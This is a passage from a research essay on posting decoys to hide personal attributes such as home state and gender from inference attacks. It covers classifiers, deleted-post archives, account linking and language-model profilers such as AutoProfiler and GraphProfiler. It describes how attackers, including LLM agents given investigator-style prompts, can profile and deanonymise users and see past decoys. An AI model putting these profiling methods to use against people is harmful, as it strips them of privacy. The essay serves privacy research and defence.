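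An attacker can benefit just from learning that someone uses decoys. BlurMe, a 2012 system, adds made-up film ratings to a person's profile to hide their gender. *Protecting Implicit Sensitive Information from Inference Attacks* (Strucks, 2019) showed that simple graphs could reveal that someone had used BlurMe on a dataset, and that a classifier could learn to tell altered profiles from originals. The attacker can then try to undo the changes, or at least stop trusting the most obvious inference.

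### When software writes the decoys

If a language model drafted Joan's decoys, as Zakhary and colleagues suggested, wording could become a useful clue again.

Peddinti and Saxena collected decoys by running TrackMeNot themselves. An attacker could copy this method by asking the same language model to write posts about Chicago in Joan's style, then using a classifier to compare them with posts she is known to have written. A current model would write far more convincing decoys than TrackMeNot did, so the error rates from 2010 are a poor guide to how well this would work. The attacker would also need some posts that were certainly Joan's, which a new account might not have.

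Joan could edit the drafts, but the more she changed, the less time she would save. She could also have the model draft her original posts, so that everything had the same style, but then she would give up her own words, which is what Zakhary and colleagues disliked about Tagvisor. Generating more decoys may not help either, judging by the test in which TrackMeNot's rate made no difference.

### Misleading a classifier about opinions

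An attacker may not know that false signals are present, and so may not try to filter them out. In *Hiding opinions from machine learning*, Waniek, Magdy and Rahwan (2022) tested decoys on classifiers that did not try to remove them. The classifiers predicted whether Twitter users were for or against abortion, atheism, feminism, Hillary Clinton or action on climate change, based on the accounts they followed or the accounts and websites they mentioned. The data covered 2,234 people, according to the *Supplementary materials for Hiding opinions from machine learning*.

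The researchers trained one classifier, a support vector machine, to find the signals most strongly linked to each opinion. They then simulated two defences: removing signals of the user's real opinion and adding signals of the opposite one. For example, someone hiding their opposition to feminism might follow accounts that support it.

Adding signals worked much better than removing them. Before any changes, the four classifiers had average F1 scores (a measure of accuracy out of 100) of about 73 to 82, compared with 63 for random guessing. Adding signals pushed three of the four below the random-guessing score, while removing signals barely affected three of them. Removal leaves all the other evidence of the user's opinion in place, and additions can outweigh that evidence. About 25 changes were enough to hide an opinion. A convolutional neural network, the most complex of the four classifiers,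 was the hardest to mislead.

This supports Joan's choice of decoys over silence, but the test favoured the defence. The researchers did not retrain the classifiers on altered accounts, and all four had learned from the same dataset. For feminism, that dataset included only 524 people, who together followed about 250,000 accounts, so some of the strongest signals were probably coincidences. One of the top signs of supporting feminism was following Imran Khan, then prime minister of Pakistan. An attacker with a different sample might not find that link, in which case following him would not help hide a user's views on feminism.

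The researchers also asked 1,143 Twitter users in the United States what 54 of these signals suggested about a person's opinion. Participants were right 33% of the time for feminism, 39% for Clinton and 50% for atheism. Most thought that someone who used the word "god" was against atheism, but the classifier had learned the opposite. Some of these mistakes were reasonable, since participants could not have known the quirks of a small dataset. Even so, a user who relies on common sense may choose decoys that have little effect.

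Waniek, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *Human intuition as a defense against attribute inference*, later compared people's choices with an algorithm's more directly. They recruited 1,168 people for several tasks. In one, participants tried to hide a Yelp reviewer's gender by choosing three of eight words to replace with synonyms. In another, they tried to hide where a set of photos came from by removing three of them. People hid information about as well as random choice did, and algorithms did much better in every task.

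The algorithms had an advantage, at least with the photos, because the classifier combined its scores in a simple way that made it easy to find the best photos to remove. Most of the tasks also involved replacing or removing something, so they are only indirect evidence about decoys. Aegis doesn't rely on this kind of intuition, because it offers Joan only topics that reduce the gap.

### When many people use the same decoys

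Decoys can also fail because they become popular. Chen, Boreli and colleagues, in *On the Effectiveness of Obfuscation Techniques in Online Social Networks* (2014), studied about 1.9 million public Facebook profiles. Their classifiers predicted gender with up to 85% accuracy from the films, music and television shows that people listed. The defence was a program that would suggest items to add, ranked by a chi-squared score, which measures how far an item's popularity among men and women differs from what chance would produce. The ranking did not depend on which classifier the attacker used.

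This took little effort for a user acting alone. Adding 20% to 30% more films to a profile brought the accuracy of gender predictions below 50%, and for most users that meant adding two or three films. But accuracy far below 50% helps an attacker who knows which profiles have decoys. In one test it dropped from 87% to 30%, so such an attacker could reverse every guess and be right 70% of the time. An accuracy of 45% is safer, because reversing the guesses gives only 55%.

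Chen and colleagues then let the attacker learn from profiles that already contained decoys. The attacker's accuracy on users with decoys rose from 45% when one person used the program to 75% when 10% of people did, and 85% when 20% did. To see why, suppose a network has 10,000 men and 10,000 women, and 900 of the women and 100 of the men list a certain film. If 1,000 other men add the film to hide their gender, 1,100 men and 900 women now list it, so listing it has become a sign of being a man.

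Choosing decoys at random from the other gender's items did not solve the problem. Updating the suggestions helped newcomers, but people who had joined earlier were left with decoys that now pointed to their real gender. When the researchers added users gradually and kept updating the suggestions, accuracy still rose until about 20% of people had decoys, and then levelled off.

The test assumes that the attacker knows the real gender of many people who are trying to hide it. Facebook might know this, but an outsider would have to learn it elsewhere or add simulated decoys to the profiles of people who display their gender. The assumption also affects how far the result applies to Aegis, whose location statistics come from geotagged posts. Joan has geotagging off, so her Chicago posts would not change those statistics. Her decoys could change the gender statistics, because the software guesses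 everyone's gender from their language.

Enough people might want decoys for this to matter. In the survey by Waniek, Magdy and Rahwan, 10% to 32% of people felt a strong need to keep their opinion on a topic private, depending on the topic and the opinion. Far fewer would probably install a program and follow its advice.

Decoys also affect people who don't add any. Chen and colleagues found that the attacker inferred these people's attributes less accurately as more of the other profiles contained decoys. That gives them some privacy they did not ask for, but it also makes an advertiser or employer more likely to draw false conclusions about them.

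### What the decoys cost readers

A film falsely listed on a profile is easy to ignore, but a decoy post appears in followers' feeds. If Joan had no real interest in the Chicago march, she would mislead followers who trusted her judgement about which events mattered. The march's organisers might also count her as a supporter who could attend.

Chen and colleagues surveyed people about adding films to their profiles and kept 158 valid responses. Respondents preferred popular, well-reviewed films. Some would add anything that protected them, while others refused to add anything that wasn't genuine. Of the 65 who commented, 12 would accept only items that fitted the image they wanted to present. The researchers then limited the suggestions to 69 popular, highly rated films, which worked nearly as well as an unrestricted choice. But with a short list, the same films would become common decoys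 sooner, and an attacker could get the list by installing the program.

Hiding one attribute may also change what people can infer about another. On Facebook, gender was closely linked to whether users said they were interested in men or women, so decoys for one also affected guesses about the other. Someone might therefore find it difficult to hide his gender while keeping his interest in men or women public.

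Decoys can also cause trouble for the user. Critics of TrackMeNot worried that it might search for bombs or drugs by accident. Joan picks her own topics, but the Chicago police could still put her on a list if she posts about a protest there.

### Does imperfect noise still help?

Supporters argue that decoys don't have to be perfect. The Next HOPE's *TrackMeNot* (2010), the description of a talk at a hacker conference, says that any search could be artificial, which puts everyone's search history in doubt. Peddinti and Saxena's results weaken this argument for the half of real searches that their attack found, since almost none of the searches it labeled as real were decoys. The other half remained hidden among thousands of decoys.

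Noise can also make profiling take more work. To filter out TrackMeNot's decoys, an attacker needs a recent sample of them and each target's earlier searches. The same sample works for every target, and a search engine already has the searches, but it may not consider filtering worthwhile for the few people who use the extension. The 2011 redesign did obscure users' interests when its developers tested it on a major search engine. An insurer who wants a rough ranking of millions of people might also decide against filtering, but an investigator studying only Joan has more reason to try.

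The argument is weaker for posts than for searches. TrackMeNot's decoys take its users almost no effort, so it is worth running even if it only slightly inconveniences the search engine. Joan has to write each decoy and ask her followers to put up with it, while an attacker who has built a filter can run it on her whole timeline automatically.

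## Old posts against new posts: why an existing account is hard to protect

If Joan started posting decoys last March, everything she posted before then is genuine, so an attacker who has those older posts does not need to recognise decoys by their wording or subject. Zakhary and colleagues designed Aegis for new Twitter profiles only, warning that an adversary could separate an account's old posts from later ones accompanied by decoys and infer the sensitive attribute from the old posts. The LocBorg paper, also by Zakhary and colleagues, does not discuss posts from before a user adopts the program.

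The restriction is a problem for campaigners, who need followers and can take years to gain them. Someone with an established account could ignore the advice and try to outweigh the old posts with decoys.

### How many decoys an old timeline needs

Suppose the Californian basketball fan from the Aegis tests installs the program after years of posting. He has posted about 500 topics, and men lead women by 45 percentage points in each. The averaging attacker therefore estimates that he is 72.5% likely to be a man. The fan wants to reduce the gap to 10 points.

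Neutral decoys, which men and women post about equally, only dilute the male lead. If N is the number of old topics, G is their average gap and m is the number of neutral decoys, the new gap is N × G / (N + m). For this to be no more than the threshold Δ, he needs:

m ≥ N × (G / Δ − 1) = 500 × (0.45 / 0.10 − 1) = 1,750

At five decoys a day, that would take him almost a year, even if he posted nothing else. He would also need 1,750 different topics, since repeats don't count.

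Decoys that lean towards women work faster. If women lead by L in each one, the requirement becomes:

m ≥ N × (G − Δ) / (L + Δ)

With L at 45 points, he needs 319 decoys. The table also shows how many he would need against a Bayesian attacker, assuming that men and women write the same number of posts overall.

| Women's lead in each decoy topic | Decoys needed, averaging attacker | Decoys needed, Bayesian attacker |
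|---|---|---|
| None | 1,750 | No number is enough |
| 5 points | 1,167 | 4,841 |
| 20 points | 584 | 1,195 |
| 45 points | 319 | 500 |

The decoys in the paper's #gowarriors example seem to have leaned towards women by only about 5 points. Topics that lean by 45 points may be scarce. The Santa Barbara group used only 40 topics with a gap of more than 30 points when it tested gender. The user in this example would need hundreds of such topics, and they would also have to fit a White Californian man.

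These figures assume that he stops writing about basketball. Suppose he instead writes about ten new topics a week, each with the usual 45-point male lead, and adds 40 neutral decoys each week. Each week's posts would have a gap of 9 points, so Aegis would count them as safe. The gap for his whole timeline would still be 14.8 points after a year, and reaching 10 would take 350 weeks, or nearly seven years, and 14,000 decoys. Aegis would not warn him about this, because it checks only the newest batch.

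### Ignoring everything after a date

These figures all apply to an attacker who averages the whole timeline. An attacker who averages only the 500 old topics gets a gap of 45 points, however many decoys the user has added.

The right date should be easy to find, because an account changes visibly when it goes from ten topics a week to fifty and starts covering new subjects. The attacker doesn't need the exact date. If the chosen date is 100 topics too early, 400 genuine topics remain and the gap is still 45 points. If it is late enough to let in 100 neutral decoys, the gap only falls to 37.5 points.

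The change can also reveal which attribute the user is hiding. If the estimates for the fan's ethnicity and state barely move, but the lead of male over female in his new posts suddenly falls from 45 points to 9, the attacker can guess that he is using decoys to hide his gender.

Old posts are less reliable evidence of where someone lives now. If Joan had moved from Boston to New York just before she installed Aegis, her old posts would point to Boston. An attacker might also see her posts about Chicago and conclude that she had moved there. But people who move usually write less about their old city's problems, and Joan would still be complaining about New York trains. To fake a move convincingly, she would have to give up those complaints, which Aegis is supposed to let her keep.

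Old posts helped the attacker in the Tagvisor tests too, and changing the hashtags on new posts does nothing about those already published.

### Deleting the old posts

Deleting old posts would hide the attribute from someone who first sees the account afterwards. If Joan deletes her posts about #signalfailure and #rentstrike, a new observer finds only #NoBanNoWall and guesses California. Deleting only some old posts also reduces the number of decoys needed, which is proportional to the number of old topics. If the basketball fan deleted 450 of his 500 topics, he would need 175 neutral decoys instead of 1,750.

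An attacker who saved a copy of the account before the deletion still has the deleted posts. *Forgetting the Forgotten with Letheia, Concealing Content Deletion from Persistent Observers* (2017) explains that comparing that copy with the current account also shows which posts are missing. Joan deleted the two posts that most strongly suggest New York, so the comparison points the attacker to them. The average of her three original topics gave New York 43%, but the average of the two she deleted gives it 55%.

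Deleting everything would avoid this, but the attacker would then have her full original timeline, and a mass deletion attracts attention. Minaei, Mouli and colleagues (2020) argue in *Deceptive Deletions for Protecting Withdrawn Posts on Social Platforms* that bulk deletion clearly signals that a user is trying to hide something damaging. They also trained a classifier to find the damaging posts among deleted tweets, using more than 4,000 deleted tweets that crowd workers had labelled as damaging or harmless. It reached an F-score of 75 out of 100, compared with 48 for random guessing. The labels reflect what strangers thought would embarrass the poster, so the result may not apply to posts that matter for a reason only the poster knows.

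Their proposed defence also uses decoys, in the form of deletions. Volunteers offer harmless posts they do not mind losing, and the system deletes some of them whenever another user deletes a damaging post. With two decoy deletions for each damaging one, the classifier's score fell to 42.

This would not help Joan much. Attackers would find it harder to tell which deleted posts are damaging, but one who wants to learn her state can average all of her archived posts without knowing which ones she regretted. Minaei and colleagues designed the system to counter an adversary who searches everyone's deletions for damaging material. They consider it impossible to protect someone from a stalker who continuously takes snapshots of their profile and knows what they regard as sensitive.

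### Who has copies

Whether deletion works therefore depends on who copied the posts first, and users usually cannot find that out. Many people rely on it anyway. Minaei and colleagues cite one study in which nearly a third of six-year-old tweets had disappeared, and another in which users had removed almost half of the Instagram pictures they posted over six months.

On Reddit, other people almost certainly have copies of older posts. *Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit* (2025) reports that the Pushshift service stored posts and comments in real time, including some that human moderators later removed. *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025) uses a Pushshift collection that covers the vast majority of visible Reddit content up to March 2023, with about 36 million posts and 254 million comments from January 2023. The collection may lack anything that users deleted before Pushshift copied it,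 but deleting something from Reddit later does not remove the copy.

The evidence for Twitter is weaker. *Digital Gatekeepers* also used a nearly complete set of tweets from one day in September 2022, about 375 million, collected through academic access that was free at the time. So outsiders could once copy almost everything, but one day of tweets would contain little of Joan's history. Someone who wanted her full history would have needed to collect her posts earlier or find someone who had.

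Platforms have made it harder to copy posts, but they can't recall copies that already exist. In August 2025, Reddit blocked the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Reddit mainly objected to AI companies taking its content from the archive, but also to the archive keeping posts that users later deleted. The archive's director was reportedly in talks in April 2026 to regain access to blocked material (Fortune, 2026). *Old Reddit could be the next casualty of Reddit's war on AI scraping* (Bell, 2026) reported that Reddit also planned to retire its public API, which outside programs use to read its posts.

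Some platforms require approved researchers to delete their copies of posts that are no longer available. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) describes how Meta periodically sends researchers lists of such posts and makes them certify that they have erased the data. TikTok requires researchers to refresh their data at least every 30 days. A university that wants to keep its access will probably comply, but a police contractor or a harasser who collected the posts without permission hasn't agreed to these rules.

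Deletion notices can even help someone who breaks the rules by keeping deleted posts. Twitter used to tell developers which tweets users had deleted so that the developers could delete their copies. Minaei and colleagues point out that a malicious collector could use these notices to flag the tweets as possibly damaging. Meta's lists of unavailable posts are a weaker clue, because a post can also become unavailable when a moderator removes it or its author makes it private.

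### Opening a new account

A user could abandon the old account and start a new one with decoys from the first day, as Zakhary and colleagues intended. This would do little for Joan, who campaigns under her own name, because anyone who searched for her name would find both accounts. If she switched to a pseudonym and invited her old followers to join her, the invitation would connect the two accounts.

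A user who already has a pseudonym loses less by switching to another. But if someone connects the abandoned account to the new one, the attacker has the kind of linked profile that Aegis assumes doesn't exist.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, measured how well language models can make this kind of connection. They split the comment histories of 5,000 Reddit users into earlier and later halves, leaving out a year of comments in between so that the halves would not discuss the same events. For each earlier half, the system had to find the same person's later half among 10,000 candidates, which were the later halves from these 5,000 users and 5,000 from other people.

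The system could leave a user unmatched when its confidence was low, so the researchers reported how many users it matched correctly when at least 90%, 98% or 99% of its matches were right. They compared it with a classical method based on the attack on the Netflix Prize data. That method used only the Reddit communities where each person had commented.

| Method | Users matched, 90% of guesses right | 98% right | 99% right |
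|---|---|---|---|
| Classical method | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Language models, simplest version | 38.3% | 20.2% | 16.0% |
| Language models, full version | 67.3% | 47.6% | 38.4% |

At the 90% level, the full version connected roughly 3,400 of the 5,000 users and made about 370 wrong matches. At the 99% level, it connected about 1,900 and made around 20 wrong matches. The classical method almost completely failed, but it couldn't read the comments, so the comparison partly shows how much more people reveal in what they write than in where they write it.

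The system matched people mainly by the content of their comments, such as lasting interests and circumstances, so changing one's writing style would be a weak defence and changing subjects might work better. In another test, Lermen and colleagues matched Reddit users across film communities by the films they discussed. At the 90% level, the system found 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

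But Aegis is meant to let users keep their subjects and public persona, so an immigration campaigner's new account would show the same politics, ethnicity and gender as her old one. It would also contain her original posts about her other interests. Preserving her persona more faithfully therefore makes the new account more similar to the old one.

### How far the result applies to a user with decoys

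Both halves of each history came from the same account, and the users had no reason to make them look different. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that such halves are inherently alike, and that two accounts run by one person might have less in common. They also selected people who had commented for at least three years and had at least 100 comments on each side of the gap. A small old account, or a new one with only a few weeks of posts, would give the system less to compare.

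Another of their tests used accounts that really were separate. The system tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles with their owners' accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum, after the researchers removed names and links from the forum accounts. Searching about 89,000 candidates, it found 45.1% of the correct accounts when 99% of its guesses were right, compared with 0.1% for the classical method. These people had publicly linked their own accounts, so they were probably less careful than someone who wanted to keep their accounts separate.

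Nobody in the tests was posting decoys. A user's decoys would add false interests to the new account, and a system might then miss the match or choose the wrong person. Lermen and colleagues argue that a well-calibrated attacker should make no more wrong guesses on ordinary accounts than on the tested accounts. That is reasonable for people who post normally, but decoys are meant to cause wrong guesses, so they might raise the error rate. But decoys also leave the user's original posts in place, and the system can match two accounts even if some details differ. Only a test with decoys could show which effect is larger.

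Reddit has many more users than the 10,000 in the largest pool the researchers tested. Extending the trend to a million candidates, they estimate that the system would still match about 35% of users at the 90% level. They call this a coarse extrapolation, since that pool is a hundred times larger.

An attacker also may not know whether a new account's owner had an earlier one. Lermen and colleagues estimate that even if only one search in 10,000 had a match, a simpler version of the system would find at least 9% of the matches with 90% of its guesses correct. This figure needs more caution. A million such searches would include 100 with a match, and the system would find nine of them, so it could make only one wrong guess. The researchers had just 5,000 searches without a match, far too few to show that errors are so rare. The result is more convincing for an attacker who already suspects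 that the person has an old account.

Once the attacker has connected the accounts, the old posts reveal as much as they would if the user had never moved. The basketball fan's old account still has a gap of 45 points, however well balanced his new one is. He would do better to delete the old account, because an attacker without a copy would have no old posts to match with the new ones. If copies exist, he is protected only as long as the attacker fails to connect them to him. The models in the test date from 2025, and newer ones would probably connect more people.

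### When different people take up a topic

Even a user who starts with a new account and balances every post can lose protection later. In the Privacy Cyborg paper, Georgiou and colleagues note that an attacker's estimates can change even if the user posts nothing new, because different people may start discussing a topic she has already posted about.

Suppose Joan has balanced her three original topics with posts about the march in Chicago and a similar event in California, as before. The next year, campaigners in New York adopt the Chicago march's hashtag for their own protests. Now 60% of the people using the hashtag are in New York and only 10% are in Illinois.

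| | New York | California | Illinois | All other states | Gap for k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| When Joan posted | 30% | 26% | 22% | 22% | 8 points |
| After the hashtag spread | 40% | 26% | 12% | 22% | 28 points |

Her decoy for Illinois has become evidence for New York. A much smaller change would have exceeded the 10-point limit. If New York's share of the hashtag had risen by 10 points and Illinois's had fallen by 10, the gap would have been 12 points.

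With only five topics, each one has a large effect on the average. In a timeline of 500 topics, the same change to one hashtag would raise New York's average share by 0.1 points. For the average to move much, many topics would have to shift in the same direction, as they might if many people in some states left the network. A long timeline gives less protection against a Bayesian attacker, because each topic multiplies the odds by the same factor however many others there are. For Joan's five topics, that change to one hashtag would raise this attacker's estimate for New York from 49% to 97%.

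Aegis wouldn't detect that an old decoy had stopped working. Privacy Cyborg monitors old and new topics and can report when an estimate changes. A program that combined the two could warn Joan and suggest another Illinois topic. But she would have to keep maintaining her old posts, and a burst of new decoys after each shift might give an attacker another date to use.

An attacker with archived posts can also choose which year's statistics to use. The people who used the hashtag when Joan did are better evidence about her than those who took it up a year later. A careful attacker would therefore use the older figures, under which her decoy still points to Illinois. If the attacker carelessly used today's figures instead, they would guess New York, which happens to be right. The choice also matters when a revealing topic becomes popular everywhere. If people across the country start using #signalfailure,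 Joan's complaint looks harmless under today's statistics but still points to New York under the older ones.

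## Language models that read the whole timeline

Aegis balances statistics about who else posts on each topic, but a language-model profiler doesn't need those statistics because it works from the posts themselves. If Joan mentions that she had to walk to work, the model can connect that with a remark from two months earlier. It can also attribute her posts about other states to an interest in the news.

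Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) started this line of research with *Beyond Memorization*, which showed that a language model could infer attributes such as location, income and education in a single pass through a person's posts. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) gives a prompt adapted from theirs. The prompt describes the task as a guessing game and the model as an expert investigator. It tells the model to review all the information in a Reddit user's comments, and the language used, then give its three best guesses.

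A list of three guesses loosely resembles Aegis's target for k = 3, except that the guesses are ranked without percentages, so there is no gap δ to measure. An attacker who gets the answer "New York, Illinois, California" can take the first guess.

### Clues that a topic count misses

*Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeats an example from earlier research. A blogger complains about waiting at a junction to make a hook turn and about the price of "34d", and remembers watching *Twin Peaks* after school. A language model can infer that the writer is a woman in Melbourne aged 45 to 50, because hook turns are a feature of Melbourne's roads, 34D is a bra size, and the series began in 1990. A topic counter might have statistics for *Twin Peaks*, but they wouldn't show that the writer is in Melbourne.

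In another example from the paper, someone posts an acceptance email from a security conference with their name masked and says it is for their first paper. A second post praises the food near campus, and the platform's location label shows their city. If that city has only one university, an attacker can search the conference's public list for a first author from that university and find the person's name. The paper's own profiling program starts from a person's name and affiliation and searches the web. It built profiles with over 90% factual accuracy in under ten minutes, for less than $3 each.

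### AutoProfiler: a step for resolving contradictions

*Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides the work among four language model agents, each with its own instructions. The Strategist chooses the next step, and the Retriever collects the user's posts in batches of ten. The Extractor lists personal facts, with up to three possible values for each, the evidence, and a confidence score from 1 to 5. The Summarizer merges these facts into the profile and resolves duplicates and contradictions. It might discard a decoy that suggests Illinois if the profile already contains stronger evidence for New York.

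The system, AutoProfiler, found an average of 86 attributes for each of 250 very active Reddit users. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 1,000 attributes and accepted every one with a confidence score of 4 or 5, and these made up 98% of the total. But the two researchers did not know the true answers and could judge only whether the inferences followed from the posts, so a convincing decoy would have misled them as well as the system.

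The Twitter data allowed a better check because the users selected were public figures and others with public profiles. AutoProfiler identified 98% of them with GPT-4 and 100% with GPT-5. After a commercial tool masked names, places and other identifying words, AutoProfiler still identified 92% with GPT-4 and 95% with GPT-5. These users may have been unusually easy to identify, since many were well known.

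Profiling a Twitter user with GPT-4 took about 30 seconds and cost $0.59 at June 2024 prices, while a person needed about an hour. If Joan added four decoys to every original post, she would have to write hundreds of posts, and reading her timeline would cost about $3, assuming the cost is proportional to the number of posts.

### Clues spread over several posts

In *What Your Posts Reveal*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 50 invented users, with ten posts each and 1,569 images in all. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a hidden profile of 28 private attributes for each user and planned which posts would contain clues to them. Of the 781 attributes the posts leaked, 8% were explicit and 28.6% implicit. The other 63.4% were "cross-post", meaning a reader had to connect clues from several posts. These shares describe the plan for the benchmark, so they don't show how often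 real people leak information this way.

The researchers' own profiler, Argus, keeps a list of hypotheses. For example, a restaurant photo may suggest that the user lives in a certain neighbourhood without proving it. Argus leaves that hypothesis open until another post, or a web or map search, supports or contradicts it. It drops contradicted hypotheses.

Peng and colleagues scored each profiler by how specific its answers were and how sensitive the attributes were:

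score = Σ (g × s) / Σ s, summed over the leaked attributes

Here g runs from 0 for a wrong answer to 1 for a fully specific one, and s is the attribute's sensitivity from 1 to 5. Naming Joan's city would therefore score higher than naming her country. On cross-post attributes, Argus scored 0.56, compared with 0.39 for a single agent with the same tools. This advantage depended on the graph that linked evidence from different posts, since Argus scored 0.38 without it.

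Checking the evidence made Argus more selective. With this step, it got 71% of attributes at least roughly right, compared with 74% without it, but its overall score was higher (0.55 versus 0.50) because its answers were more specific or concerned more sensitive attributes. A similar check might make decoys less effective, since a post about a march in Chicago is weak evidence that its author lives there.

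The benchmark may overstate how well the attack would work on real accounts. Gemini planned the clues, so there was always something to find, and Argus used the same model as one of its components. Images also mattered a great deal, since a model that read only the text scored 0.22 overall, against 0.55 for Argus. This is a further problem for Joan because decoy hashtags don't change her photos. If she often posts pictures from New York but none from the events in her decoys, that difference is a clue.

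### GraphProfiler: tracing an inference to its posts

*GraphProfiler* tested a profiler designed to show which posts led to each inference. The profiler stores every post separately and has a language model extract details such as jobs, places, studies and money worries. It joins these details in a graph and links each one to the post it came from. To infer an attribute, the profiler retrieves the relevant part of the graph and has the model answer and cite the records it used. The profiler could trace over 98% of its predictions to particular posts.

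The researchers compared it with AutoProfiler and with the single-pass method of Staab and colleagues, using GPT-4o for all three.

| Data | Attributes | GraphProfiler | Single pass | AutoProfiler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthPAI, 269 invented users | Eight, including location | 86.7% | 88.7% | 88.3% |
| PANDORA, 208 Reddit users | Age and sex | 84.6% | 92.1% | 57.0% |

AutoProfiler did badly on PANDORA mainly because it failed to finish for 64 of the 208 people, most of whom had long histories. Du and colleagues had reported that it could handle more than 1,500 comments. The single-pass method failed for only seven people, whose comments did not fit in the model's input. Among the people for whom all three methods finished, the single-pass method was right 94.8% of the time, so an attacker doesn't need an elaborate system.

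Decoys could have defeated some of these methods by making a timeline too long to read, but GraphProfiler finished for every user, and newer models accept longer inputs than GPT-4o.

The scores are limited evidence of how well a language model could infer Joan's home state. PANDORA's test did not include location. SynthPAI's did, but the scoring accepted a correct broader region, so "United States" could count as a success for someone in New York. Language models playing people with set profiles also wrote SynthPAI's comments, which may make the clues easier for other language models to recognise.

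Guessing can also inflate scores. In Al Ameen's set of sixteen invented people, always giving the most common answer was right for 52.7% of the questions. Several language models scored between 53% and 70% on the versions of the data they fully covered, even when a question counted as solved if any one of them got it right. Guessing helps much more with sex than with home state, because there are 50 states to choose from.

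### Can extra posts dilute the evidence?

The PANDORA users had written an average of 450 comments each, but the median inference cited only about 3% of a person's comments, or around a dozen for someone with 450. The researchers took 30 people whose attributes GraphProfiler had inferred correctly, deleted the cited comments, rebuilt the graph and repeated the inference. In a separate test, they deleted the same number of comments at random.

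| Comments deleted | Still correct, PANDORA | Still correct, SynthPAI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Random | 88.3% | 80.9% |
| Cited | 73.3% | 66.4% |

Deleting the cited comments made many more inferences fail than deleting random comments did. The loss from random deletion probably overstates how much random comments matter, because the researchers chose only inferences that had succeeded the first time, and some would have failed on a second run even with nothing deleted. The sample is also small. The PANDORA percentages are consistent with 60 inferences, of which 53 still succeeded after random deletion and 44 after deletion of the cited comments.

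In these tests, a few comments had far more influence than the rest. When the model was given only the cited comments, it still got 51.9% of the PANDORA attributes right, compared with 7.5% from the same number of random comments. By contrast, deleting a dozen topics out of 450 would hardly change an average, because each topic has the same small weight.

This suggests that neutral decoys would offer little protection. The other 97% of a person's comments were already a kind of filler, and the profiler usually succeeded anyway. In the Aegis example of the basketball fan, most of the protection came from dilution, so most of it might disappear against this kind of attacker. But the experiment only deleted evidence and didn't test adding contrary evidence. Nearly three quarters of the PANDORA inferences survived deleting every cited comment, which also shows how widely evidence can be spread.

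Al Ameen tested additions, but on company records. Four language models recovered between 114 and 158 of 188 facts from the original records, and between 119 and 162 after Al Ameen added neutral, true sentences, so the additions did not make the facts harder to recover. The records stated these facts plainly, which makes them easier to find than a home state that someone has only hinted at. Al Ameen also mentions earlier work on personal data in which contradictory additions failed to overturn a well-supported inference, but gives no figures for it.

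In the closest test on personal posts, Du and colleagues replaced 10% of each SynthPAI user's comments with random comments by other people. AutoProfiler's average accuracy over eight attributes fell only from 87.0% to 86.2%. But they replaced only two or three of each user's roughly 26 comments, and the replacements did not all suggest the same false answer. Joan's decoys, by contrast, could make up 80% of her timeline and consistently suggest the same two states.

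### One bus strike and four decoys

Suppose Joan opens a new account and posts about a bus strike in her New York State city without naming the city or state. She then adds two decoy posts that suggest Illinois and two that suggest California, all on subjects that fit her public persona.

| Post | New York | California | Illinois | All other states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Day three of the #busstrike. Walked to work in the snow again." | 70% | 5% | 5% | 20% |
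| News of an immigration march in Chicago | 10% | 10% | 60% | 20% |
| Support for an immigration bill in Illinois | 10% | 10% | 60% | 20% |
| News of a farm workers' rally in California | 10% | 60% | 10% | 20% |
| Comment on a Los Angeles vote about immigration raids | 10% | 60% | 10% | 20% |
| Average | 22% | 29% | 29% | 20% |

The averaging attacker now ranks New York third. With k = 3, the decoys cut the gap from 65 points to 7, and Aegis would count Joan's state as hidden. A Bayesian attacker with the population shares used earlier would be 92% sure she lived in Illinois.

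A language-model profiler might reach a different answer. The first post describes what Joan did that day, and the strike would only have made her walk if she lived or worked near it. The other four are about public events that anyone who follows immigration politics could have written about from anywhere, so they are consistent with her living somewhere else.

The first post's date is another clue. A profiler with web access could look for bus strikes that were in their third day on that date, and the snow would rule out Los Angeles. If the only match was in Buffalo, the attacker would learn Joan's city as well as her state. Ten more posts about Illinois would lower New York's average further, but they would not change this evidence.

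The model could also guess wrong. Several cities might have had strikes that week, or the model might mistake the Illinois bill for local politics and guess Illinois. The example shows only why balanced topics do not guarantee a balanced answer.

Joan could even reveal her state without giving Aegis anything to balance. If she wrote only that she had walked to work in the snow because "the drivers are still out", Aegis might have no statistics on any topic in the post. It would then publish the post without suggesting a decoy, but a profiler could still connect it with the strike.

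### Decoys with false details

Joan could write decoys that suggest a different city from the one suggested by the remark about her walk. She might complain about missing a train at a particular Chicago station, or about her Chicago landlord raising the rent. A model that found four such posts and only one about a bus strike might well conclude that she lived in Chicago.

False details have worked against language models in chatbot prompts. *PromptPET* (Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that adds plausible false information to a user's prompt, beside the true information, and later removes the unwanted parts of the reply. This gave 45.3% more privacy than methods that deleted details or made them vaguer. But the test covered single prompts, and the researchers excluded attackers who look for contradictions between prompts over time. A profiler that reads Joan's whole timeline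 can look for contradictions between her posts.

*Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (2025) also found that decoys helped. Its attacker saw only which websites an AI research assistant visited and tried to reconstruct the user's prompt from them. Running one decoy prompt alongside the real one made the reconstruction clearly worse. However, this attacker had much less to help separate real interests from false ones, because a list of websites contains no personal remarks, such as a mention of walking to work.

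Invented details would also be hard to combine with Aegis's goal of hiding the true value among k possible values. Joan can plausibly follow the news in three states, but a profiler may notice the contradiction if she claims to commute in all three on the same morning. She could instead invent a consistent life in Chicago, but then she would be trying to make one false state look most likely, and her original posts about New York trains would still contradict it. The invented weather, train delays and local events would also have to match public records.

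A post about an invented Chicago landlord would also be worse for her followers than one about a real march in Chicago, because it would deceive them, while the post about the march may only bore them.

An attacker who suspected decoys could add a sentence to the prompt warning the model that some posts may be misleading and telling it to give more weight to what the writer did in person. This would take far less work than training a new classifier on altered posts, as an attacker might do against Tagvisor, but it might lead the model to dismiss genuine posts.

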